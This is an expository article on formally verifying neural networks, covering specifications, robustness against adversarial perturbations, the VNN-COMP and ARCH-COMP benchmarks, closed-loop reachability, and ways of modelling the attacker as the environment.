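# Formal verification of neural networks against correctness specifications

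## The three parts of a verification question

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system always meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers first developed it for computer hardware and software, and Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use it, as Wing noted in *Trustworthy AI* (2020). In the past decade, researchers have applied the same methods to neural networks, the trained programs used for image recognition, speech recognition and many other tasks. Here the system is a trained network, and the requirement is usually that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

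A verification problem has three ingredients: a system S, an environment E and a specification φ. The standard notation puts them together as

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

which reads "S, operating in E, satisfies φ". S is the thing under verification, whether a program, a circuit or a network. E is everything that supplies the system's inputs. φ is a mathematically precise statement of what the system must always do. The double bar places the system in its environment, and the symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies". E is the easiest of the three to forget, and Wing's reason for writing it out is that every proof rests on assumptions about the surroundings. For the code that drives a printer or a disk, say, E might be a model of the operating system, and a proof about the driver holds only as far as that model does.

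*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure that takes S, E and φ as inputs and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates φ. Some tools also attach a proof to a "yes", but many don't. This difference arises because φ is a statement about all inputs that E can supply. One bad input is enough to refute it, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running the system on that input, without trusting the verifier. Justifying a "yes" requires an argument that covers every input.

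A recent software project shows all three parts in a simple form. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to try to crash it. Based on the details in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), S is any one of 239 such test programs, compiled for the RISC-V processor design. E is every input under 64 megabytes, along with a model of Linux and a fixed memory limit. φ is the property that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote the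 proofs, and the core of Rocq, a program for checking formal proofs, verified them.

The proofs cover every input up to the size limit, whereas a fuzz test tries only some of them. Attempting the proofs also turned up counterexamples. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports hundreds of bugs found this way that fuzzing had missed, including an input-triggered buffer overflow in the library libexpat. The guarantee holds only for the chosen S, E and φ. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other ways into the library, and a library could return a wrong answer without crashing and still satisfy φ.

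People want to know whether a neural network's answer is right, but that is much harder to specify than a property like "does not crash". Verifying that a network does not crash would be close to worthless, because it carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps and nearly always returns something. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. Stating its correctness formally would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify weaker properties that they can write down, mainly robustness, which is roughly the requirement that a small change in the input should not change the answer.

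### What a network computes

The networks being verified are mostly feedforward, meaning that each layer passes its output to the next and nothing loops back. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies an activation function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). Training sets the weights and biases, and verification usually begins once they are fixed.

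The most common activation function in this field is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Without a function like this between the layers, the network would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant, and adding layers would not let it compute anything more.

A classification network computes a score for each class and labels the input with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If "stop sign" is correct and scores 4.1, and the runner-up, "speed limit", scores 3.8, the margin is 0.3. If the margin is positive, the label is correct, so we can check the label by checking the sign of one number.

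A trained network, as defined here, is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input, so S can stand for it just as well as for a compiled program. Wing calls machine-learned models inherently probabilistic and describes the numbers on a network's connections as probabilities, but the weights here can be any numbers, including negative ones. Chance enters through the data the network will receive.

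Being an ordinary function does not make it a readable one. Bollig gives a network with two inputs and three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

Bollig also shows a network of the same shape with untidy weights, like those training produces, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. At the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93) it returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. From these results alone, it appears to compute the maximum slightly inaccurately. But its last layer adds 0.07 to positive multiples of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the network can never return less than 0.07. It is therefore wrong for every pair of negative numbers, such as (−5, −5), where it returns 0.07 instead of −5.

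### Adversarial examples and test accuracy

Developers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy on a test set, which is a collection of labelled inputs kept out of training. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that high test accuracy does not guarantee correct labels for nearby inputs, because changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. An input altered to make a network fail is called an adversarial example. The alteration can also be visible. Wing's examples include graffiti that prevents a classifier from recognising a stop sign, and noise added to a picture of a benign skin lesion that makes a classifier report it as malignant.

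A network can have excellent accuracy and still have adversarial examples all around its test images, because accuracy is only the share of a finite test set that the network classifies correctly. If future inputs are drawn at random from the same source as the test set, accuracy supports a statistical estimate of how often the network will classify them correctly. It doesn't show whether the network is correct on any particular input outside the test set, and the estimate doesn't cover an attacker's inputs, because they aren't chosen at random.

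Testers cannot close the gap by adding more inputs either. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 greyscale image can go up one brightness level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, more than 10³⁷⁴, around a single original. This count ignores pixels that are already fully black or white. Nobody could test that many images. Wing makes the general point that verification's advantage is that it removes the need to try inputs one at a time.

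### Robustness as a specification

By the late 2010s, researchers had many methods for producing adversarial examples but no agreed definition of robustness against them. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proposed treating adversarial robustness as a verification problem in which the network is S, the attacker is E, and robustness is φ.

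The attacker belongs to the environment, E, because E is whatever supplies the inputs, and here the attacker supplies them. The notation doesn't require the environment to be passive or indifferent to the outcome.

Their Definition 1 states what the attacker is looking for. Let f be the network, so that f(x) is its label for the input x. Let X̃ be a set of admissible inputs, let μ be a function that measures how different two inputs are, and let α and β be two numbers. Given x, the task is to find an input x* that meets three constraints:

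1. Admissibility: x* belongs to X̃.
2. Distance: x* differs from x, as measured by μ, by no more than α.
3. Target behaviour: the change from x to x* alters the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants, by at least β.

If such an x* exists, the network has failed for the input x. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues fits the pattern neatly. Admissibility requires that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1, so that x* is still an image. The distance constraint puts a limit α on the length of the vector of pixel changes. The target behaviour is that f(x*) equals some wrong label picked in advance. (Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that works, and Dreossi and colleagues have an optimisation version of the definition for that.)

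Definition 1 describes a violation, and the specification φ states that no violation exists. An x* that meets all three constraints is therefore the counterexample that comes with a "no" answer. Admissibility and distance together define the perturbation set, which contains all the inputs the attacker may present in place of x, so these two constraints belong to E. Negating the target behaviour constraint gives φ. The definition works only if the property and its violation are kept distinct, and Dreossi and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. When they turn to verification tools, they write the target behaviour as the statement that every x* keeps the original label, which is the property itself rather than its violation.

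When φ requires the label to stay the same throughout the perturbation set of x, the property is called local robustness. It is defined for a single input, so proving it for one photograph of a stop sign does not prove it for another.

The triple came from an earlier white paper, which Seshia and two co-authors wrote in July 2016 and revised in 2017. They published a further revision in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2022. Seshia and colleagues list five challenges in transferring the approach from software to AI. The first three are that E, φ and S are hard to write down: nobody can enumerate what a car may meet in rush-hour traffic, nobody has a specification for "recognises pedestrians", and a learning system may change after the proof is done. Dreossi and colleagues avoid all three by narrowing the question to a fixed network, an attacker with a stated budget, and a property that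 refers to the network's own answer on x rather than to whether x shows a pedestrian.

Wing proposes replacing the environment with data and writes the problem as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the model, P is the property and D describes the data the model will receive, including data nobody has seen yet. This changes the problem for fairness, because whether a hiring tool is fair depends on who applies, so a proof has to deal with whole distributions of applicants. For robustness, the difference mostly disappears, because Wing's first suggestion for D is the set of all perturbations up to a given size, which is equivalent to the attacker that Dreossi and colleagues describe.

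### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification. It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

In verification terms, an attack is a search for a counterexample. Finding one proves that the network violates its specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network satisfies it, because the search may have looked in the wrong places. Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" broadly enough to include such best-effort searches, provided they start from a formal specification, and mention that they are also called "semi-formal". This broad usage is harmful only if someone reports a network as verified because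 a search found no counterexample.

For ReLU networks, a verifier can in principle be both sound and complete. Bollig shows this by translating the network into linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers in which an algorithm can decide whether any sentence is true. The translation states, for each neuron, that either its weighted sum z is at most zero and its output is zero, or z is positive and its output is z. It covers robustness and any other property expressible in this logic. The translation is quick, but deciding the resulting sentence can take very long, and networks in use may have millions of parameters. Many practical verifiers therefore give up completeness and keep soundness, with "unknown" as a third possible answer. Soundness here is a property of the method on paper, and programs that implement sound methods have returned wrong verdicts.

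### A network small enough to follow by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B. Its scores are

A = 2.5

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first layer computes the two ReLUs. The second layer adds their outputs to get B's score and uses only a bias of 2.5 for A's score. At the original input, (0, 0), both ReLUs are zero, so B scores 0, the label is A, and the margin is 2.5.

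The attacker may move each coordinate by at most 1 in either direction, so the perturbation set is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. For Definition 1, every pair of real numbers is admissible, μ is the larger of the two coordinate changes, and α is 1. The target behaviour is that B scores at least 2.5, so a tie counts as a success for the attacker. The specification φ is that the margin, 2.5 − B, is positive on the whole square.

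Testing a single point is easy. At (0.5, 0.5), the first ReLU outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so B scores 1 and A wins by 1.5. This is one more passed test, but the square contains infinitely many points, and the question is whether A wins at all of them.

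## Deciding what the system is

In the two-class example, S is a pair of formulas, so it is clear what a proof would be about, but a network in use is part of a larger system. In a car that brakes by itself, a camera takes a picture, ordinary code resizes it, a network outputs whether there is an obstacle, a controller decides how hard to brake, and the car slows at a rate that depends on its weight and the road. S could be the network alone, the network with the code on either side of it, or the whole car. A wider S lets φ come closer to what people want, which is that the car doesn't hit anything. But a verifier works only on mathematics, so everything in S and E needs a mathematical description, and the model used to describe tyres and wet roads may be wrong.

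### The file that a verifier reads

Each task at VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, consists of two files and a time limit. One file contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that stores a network as a graph of standard operations together with its weights. The other file contains conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, written in the VNN-LIB language. The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks in 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

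In practice, S is the ONNX file. Developers usually train a network in other software, such as PyTorch, and then convert it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a proof covers only the converted version, although most publications assume that it carries over to the original. The conversion is largely manual and unverified. ONNX also lacks a precise definition of what its operations compute. When Cordeiro and colleagues looked up convolution, the basic operation of image networks, the documentation gave one sentence and no formula. Two programs could therefore compute slightly different functions from the same file, even if they rounded numbers in the same way. A working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

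### The code on either side of the network

Cordeiro and colleagues write a program that contains a network as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). Here e turns things in the world into the numbers that the network f accepts, u turns the output of f back into something with a meaning, and s is the rest of the program. Anyone who verifies only f but wants a conclusion about the whole program needs three proofs:

1. The network f has some property Ξ.
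2. Any network with property Ξ, placed between e and u, has a property Φ that concerns things in the world.
3. Any component with property Φ gives the whole program the desired property Ψ.

A neural network verifier proves only that f has property Ξ. The step from Ξ to Φ can fail for mundane reasons. Suppose one input is a yes-or-no switch, which e encodes as 1 or 0. Listing the allowed values one by one in the query slows verification drastically, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with the switch at 0.97, which is not a possible setting.

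If e and u are simple, it is easier to fold them into the file. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from a competition for verifying machines with neural network controllers, describes a spacecraft-docking controller whose scaling steps became extra linear layers. A proof must account for such steps. Another controller in the competition sends f(x) − 10 to its motor, so a proof about f(x) alone would be about a controller whose every command is off by 10.

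### Adding parts to the file

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks build much more than scaling into the network. In one of them, ml4acopf, a network predicts how much power each generator in a grid should produce to meet demand, because the exact calculation is slow. The prediction must respect the grid's physical limits: power in and out must balance at every node of the grid, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their ranges. Checking these limits requires sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express. The benchmark therefore adds a second part to the network, which takes the prediction and computes how badly it violates each limit. The property φ is then simply that the violations stay below a tolerance.

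The merge gives φ a physical meaning, but it makes verification harder because it adds sigmoids, squares and trigonometric functions to a trained network that contains only ReLUs and matrix multiplications. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in 2026, settled 68 of the 69 tasks. PyRAT, third overall, settled 40.

LinearizeNN adds a part in front of the network as well as behind it. The network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and nobody can write down which images an aircraft two metres left of the centre line would see. The benchmark instead joins the controller to an image generator, another network, which draws the view from four numbers: the sideways position p, the heading error θ, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that vary the surroundings. The merged file therefore goes directly from the aircraft's position to a steering command. Its designers wanted to know whether they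 could replace this complicated function with a set of linear formulas, each for one region of positions. For each region, φ is

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U

where x is the input, y is the steering command, Ax + b is the linear formula, and L and U are the allowed errors. The limits on y depend on x, and VNN-LIB could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the designers also added a connection that copies the input to the output and a layer that evaluates the formula. Most tools settled all 60 tasks, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. An engineer who has such a proof can study the aircraft's motion using the linear formulas, which are far easier to work with than the network.

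### Merging a controller with the laws of motion

Other benchmarks combine a controller with a model of how the machine moves, so that a proof can cover the machine's behaviour over unlimited time. For example, let x be a position on a line, and let the controller choose a step u, so that the next position is x + u. The controller is u = −x/2, which a ReLU network can compute as ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). The property to check is whether the position settles at 0 from any starting point.

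Simulating it for a thousand steps would leave step 1,001 open. A better way is to find a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Such a quantity is a Lyapunov function. Here V(x) = |x| works, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so V is also a ReLU network. The merged file takes x, runs the controller, adds the step, and outputs the change in V:

V(x + u) − V(x) = |x/2| − |x| = −|x|/2

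This is negative for every x except 0. A verifier can check it like any other property of a ReLU network. Because the result holds for one step from any position, it also holds for every later step.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark models a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane. The equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so the designers trained a small ReLU network to imitate them and merged it with the controller and the Lyapunov function V. Each task covers the states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The merged network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, according to the table of benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues, but only two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 80 tasks. Two other tools, PyRAT and NNV, each found a few counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

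Another of these benchmarks, cersyve, concerns safety rather than settling down. A third network, the certificate, marks out a supposedly safe set of states. φ requires that this set contain no forbidden state and that the machine, once inside the set, stay there (forward invariance). The merged file holds the certificate, the controller, the model of motion and the safety constraints, and the verifier must cover the entire bounded state space rather than the surroundings of one data point. Of the 12 tasks in 2026, six had proofs and six had counterexamples. Three tools found all six counterexamples but proved none of the true cases.

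### Whether the merged file is still the system

The obvious objection is that nobody deploys these merged files. How serious this is depends on what the designers added.

This problem is minor for ml4acopf because the merged file contains the predictor with its weights unchanged, and the added part only measures its output. If the formulas for the limits are right, the proof applies to the predictor that an operator would run.

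LinearizeNN is more exposed because its proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and the aircraft's real camera may deliver others. LSNC-ReLU has a similar problem, since its proof is about a network that imitates equations, which themselves only approximate the drone's physics. Extending the proof even to those equations would require bounding the network's imitation error and showing that V still decreases with that error included. In the one-dimensional example, if the real motor moves five times as far as the model assumes, the next position is x − 5x/2 = −1.5x. The position then swings further from 0 at every step, even though the proof about the merged file is correct.

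In these two cases, the added part belongs to E or to the machinery between E and the network. It can be written into the same file, since S ∥ E ⊨ φ is a claim about S and E together. However, describing the result as "the controller is verified" without mentioning the model could mislead readers.

The objection is strongest where a benchmark's designers replaced the network. NN4Sys includes learned indexes, which predict where a database keeps a record. A real learned index is a tree of networks in which the first network chooses which one runs next. Verifiers could not handle that switch, so the designers trained one larger network instead. α,β-CROWN proved every NN4Sys task in 2026, but its proofs about learned indexes apply only to the larger network, and no property of the networks in the original tree has been proved.

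VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, may make some of these workarounds unnecessary because it can express nonlinear formulas and properties of several networks at once. Designers will have less need to encode a formula inside a network, but they will still need a model of the drone or the runway, whatever file format they use.

### Judging a camera by whether the car stays safe

Perception networks, which interpret camera images, have the same problem as the classifier of animal pictures, because nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) propose instead to treat the whole vehicle as the system and state φ in terms of distances on the road, which are easy to define.

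Their example is automatic emergency braking. S contains the image classifier and the braking controller, E is everything else, and φ requires that the car always stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle ahead. In temporal logic, a notation for properties that unfold over time, this is

G₍₀,T₎ ( ‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2 )

where G means "at every moment", T is the length of the run, and x_ego and x_obs are the positions of the car and the obstacle. There are far too many possible images to try, so Dreossi, Jha and Seshia narrow the search by first analysing the car without the network:

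1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and find the situations in which the car stays safe.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and find the situations in which the car stays safe even so.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. What remains is the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the classifier.
4. Search that region for images that the real classifier gets wrong, and check whether each mistake leads to a violation of φ.

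The method found both harmless and dangerous mistakes in Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. In one image the classifier missed a car that was too far away to matter. In another it missed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to be a hazard. A test of the classifier alone would count these as equal errors.

The method assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst case. This is plausible for a single obstacle, where the worst outcome is never braking. It may be false for other machines, because a network that changes its answer from one frame to the next could disrupt a controller in ways that a consistently wrong one would not. In that case, the search would skip dangerous situations.

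*VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a toolkit that works with driving and robotics simulators. A user describes the possible scenes in terms of objects, positions and colours rather than pixels. VerifAI picks a scene, runs the simulator, and scores how close the run came to violating φ. Some of its search methods use the score to choose the next scene. In one experiment, a car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle once a network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. The search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can respond by, for example, adding pictures of cones in front of orange cars to the training data.

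VerifAI sampled 1,000 configurations of a cart that balances a pole, and the controller failed in 38 of them. Like any attack, this kind of sampling can't prove that a property holds.

### Following every possible trajectory

Proofs about a whole machine usually rely on closed-loop reachability. The loop is closed because the network's command changes the machine's state, and the new state is the network's next input. The equations of motion have the form ẋ = g(x, u), where x is the state, u is the command and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its command in between. A reachability tool follows a whole set of states at once:

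1. Begin with the set of all allowed initial states.
2. Pass the set through the network, to get a set that contains every command the network could give.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could pass through while it holds one of those commands for one interval.
4. Compare this set with the unsafe region. Then take the states at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and repeat from step 2 until the time is up.

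If the computed sets never touch the unsafe region, the machine is safe for that period. If they do, the answer is usually "unknown", because the computed sets are larger than the true ones and the overlap may contain no state the machine can actually reach. The tool can then split the initial set into smaller pieces and try each one.

The excess can grow very fast. For the one-dimensional controller with x between −1 and 1, the command u = −x/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges must allow for every pairing of x and u, so it computes that x + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because x + u equals x/2. After ten steps, the tool's range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true range extends to less than 0.001. Practical tools therefore keep formulas that record how the command depends on the state. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach,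 for example, describe the machine's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

Four tools took part in ARCH-COMP 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were the same as the year before. The table summarises the results that Sasaki and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Outcome |
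|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proofs from all four tools |
| TORA (cart on a spring) | Stay within bounds for 20 s, or reach a goal within 5 s | Proofs for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | Reach a goal within 10 s | Proofs from three tools |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set for 3 s | Proofs from three tools |
| Quadrotor | Reach a given altitude and stay there, within 5 s | Proofs from two tools |
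| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | Proofs for both controllers |
| Single pendulum | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 s to 1 s | Proofs from three tools, a violation from immrax |
| Double pendulum | Stay within bounds for up to 1 s | A proof for one controller, a counterexample for the other |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | Depends on the descent rate and the pilot |
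| Airplane | Keep position and angles in range for 2 s | Counterexample |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a distance-dependent speed limit for 40 s | Unsolved |
| CartPole | Hold the pole upright from 8 s to 10 s | A proof only for a smaller initial set |

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which is 0.2 plus 0.002054 times the distance to the target. The initial states also leave very little slack. At the nearest allowed starting point, 70 units away along both axes, the limit is 0.403 and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, so a small excess in the computed set is enough to cross the limit. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of initial velocities was halved. In CartPole, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run takes 500 rounds of the procedure, each of which can add excess. CORA succeeded only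 after the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of its volume.

The verdict on the same network can change with the model of the system around it. For the single pendulum, three tools modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved the requirement. A fourth tool, immrax, can only represent a controller that reacts continuously. Under that assumption, a simulated pendulum failed to enter the safe range in time.

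In VerticalCAS, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the requirement should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response. The tools checked only two pilot behaviours, one that always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations and one that picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder at each step. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, they proved the requirement for the first behaviour but found a counterexample for the second, so the requirement is false at that speed. At 19.5 feet per second they proved it for both, but this doesn't prove it for every choice of accelerations, because the acceleration that looks worst at each step need not be the worst over ten steps.

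Including the controlled physical system in S also limits the size of network that can be verified. None of the ARCH-COMP controllers has more than about a thousand neurons, and they receive positions, speeds and angles directly, as if the sensors were perfect. At VNN-COMP, where S is the network alone, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The cruise-control result is probably the best argument for verifying the whole machine. It proves that a car keeps its distance, which matters more to a passenger than a proof that some output stays within some range. But the proof assumes a particular formula for air drag and a braking command of exactly −2 from the car ahead, so it doesn't apply if that car brakes harder. Accepting such assumptions for a more useful proof seems reasonable for a pendulum or a spacecraft, because engineers have long had good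 equations for them. No equations describe what a camera on a street will see, and a proof based on invented ones would be hard to trust. Most work on image networks therefore takes the network alone as S, and the only assumption about the world it has to state is which changes to the input to allow.

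## Describing the attacker as the environment

A verifier needs an exact set of inputs to check, so a threat such as "someone puts a sticker on a stop sign" is too vague. To make the threat precise, an analyst decides what the attacker can change in the original input x, and by how much. These choices define the perturbation set P(x).

### Norm balls

The simplest perturbation sets limit the size of the change. Let d = x* − x be the list of changes to the individual pixels. A norm turns this list into a single number, and a norm ball of radius ε contains every x* for which that number is at most ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual choices. For a three-pixel image and the change d = (0.3, −0.4, 0), they work out as follows:

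- L0 counts the pixels that change, which gives 2.
- L2 is the ordinary length of the list, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, 0.4.

This altered image is inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.4 but outside the L2 ball of the same radius. Its L1 distance from the original, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7.

In the two-class network with original input (0, 0), the L∞ ball of radius 1 is the square from before. The L2 ball of radius 1 is a disc inside that square, so a proof for the square would also cover the disc. The L0 ball of radius 1 consists of the two axes, because the attacker may give one coordinate any value. The attacker can therefore choose (2, 0), where B scores 4 and A scores 2.5, so the specification is false for this set whether or not it holds for the square.

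An L∞ ball is a box, with a separate range for each input, and verifiers handle boxes easily. In the VNN-COMP benchmark on vision transformers, each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may change by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. The benchmark on traffic signs uses radii from 1 to 15, and the one on the 138-million-parameter image classifier perturbs anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, as Ladner and colleagues report.

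L0 balls are more awkward to describe. If the attacker may change any three of 784 pixels, the set is a union of about 80 million boxes, one for each choice of three pixels. The set is much simpler if the analyst knows in advance which pixels the attacker can change. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia describe this case with a mask that marks each pixel as fixed or free. If the free pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, a single box covers anything that could hide that part of the picture. A 5-by-5 sticker that could be anywhere on a 28-by-28 image needs 576 such boxes, one per position.

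### Changes with a meaning

A box lets every pixel move independently, but many real changes move all the pixels together. Sets for such changes usually have the form

P(x) = { T(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

where T is a transformation and z is a short list of settings. For brightness, z is a single number added to every pixel. If z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, P(x) is a line segment inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 (as long as no pixel hits its limit). A proof for the ball covers the segment, but a network can fail elsewhere in the ball and still be right along the whole segment.

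A colour change can be described by two settings, a shift in hue and a shift in saturation. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, applied the same two shifts to every pixel in an image, trying up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts per image. This reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a network trained to resist small pixel changes from 87.3% to 8.4%. The shifted images still clearly show a frog or a truck, but they are far from the originals in every norm.

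Rotation has one parameter, the angle, but the pixels of a rotated picture don't line up with the original grid, so software has to interpolate and round. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that image transformations therefore do not compose. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 30, whereas successive changes in a norm ball add up. A guarantee about angles has to include a bound on the interpolation error.

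For camera motion, the MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. The camera may move along one axis or turn about another, by distances such as 0.00001 metres and angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The designers computed the views within that range and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. A motion described by one number thus becomes a box with 5,376 dimensions, one for each colour value in a 32-by-56 image. Most images in the box match no camera position, so a counterexample may be a picture the camera could never take.

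*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula for the pixel values in terms of the camera's position. It then bounds each pixel by linear functions of the position instead of by two constants, which loses less information. Homographies relate two views of a flat surface. In the case study, a runway classifier turned out to be vulnerable to camera motion.

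### Sentences and learned shifts

Text has no pixels to nudge, so the safeNLP benchmark works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. One of its two networks has to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers built each perturbation set in three steps:

1. Take a question and generate rewordings, by altering characters and words and by asking a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase it.
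2. Convert each rewording to an embedding of 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.

If embeddings had only two numbers, and the rewordings were at (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6), the box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second. φ requires the network to recognise every point in the box as such a question. There are 1,080 tasks of this kind, some on medical queries.

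Hardly any points in the box correspond to a sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. The box can miss rewordings that nobody generated, and it can include sentences that mean something else. Vicuna, for example, rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of the second sentence falls inside the box, a proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. Smaller boxes are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. Boxes built from rewordings were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences than balls around single sentences, so they are worth the extra work, but they don't close the gap.

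Fog and snow have no simple formula either. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a generative network G to produce them, and define the set as

P(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ r }

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the typical setting and its spread for the image x, both computed by networks. The verifier receives G and the classifier joined into one network, like the image generator and controller in LinearizeNN. In the VNN-COMP version, G slants handwritten digits. The merged network has 792 inputs, of which 784 hold the original digit and the other eight describe the slant. Because σ(x) rescales z, the same r can permit a strong slant on one digit and a slight one on another, so radii are hard to compare between images or generators.

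As with LinearizeNN, the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Wu and colleagues suggest examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps only when verification fails. If G never produces heavy fog, the proof may succeed, leaving no counterexample to examine. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that people also check the learned shifts, which at least addresses this case.

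Sets of plausible variations can include much larger changes than sets of arbitrary noise. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) compares the two for networks that label every pixel of a face photograph. At the same noise setting, 84.27% of pixels had a certified correct label under plausible variations, compared with 26.87% under independent noise. The guarantees cover different sets, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the network withstands arbitrary noise any better.

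### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, and can calculate which changes would do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. This difference affects how the attacker can search P(x), but doesn't change what P(x) contains.

A proof of local robustness establishes that f(x*) = f(x) for every x* in P(x), however the attacker arrived at x*. An attacker who has stolen the weights or uses an unpublished method still has to submit some input, and if that input is in P(x), the label stays the same. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, regard this as the way out of a cycle in which the next attack breaks each new defence. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 proposed defences in total were weaker than reported, according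 to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

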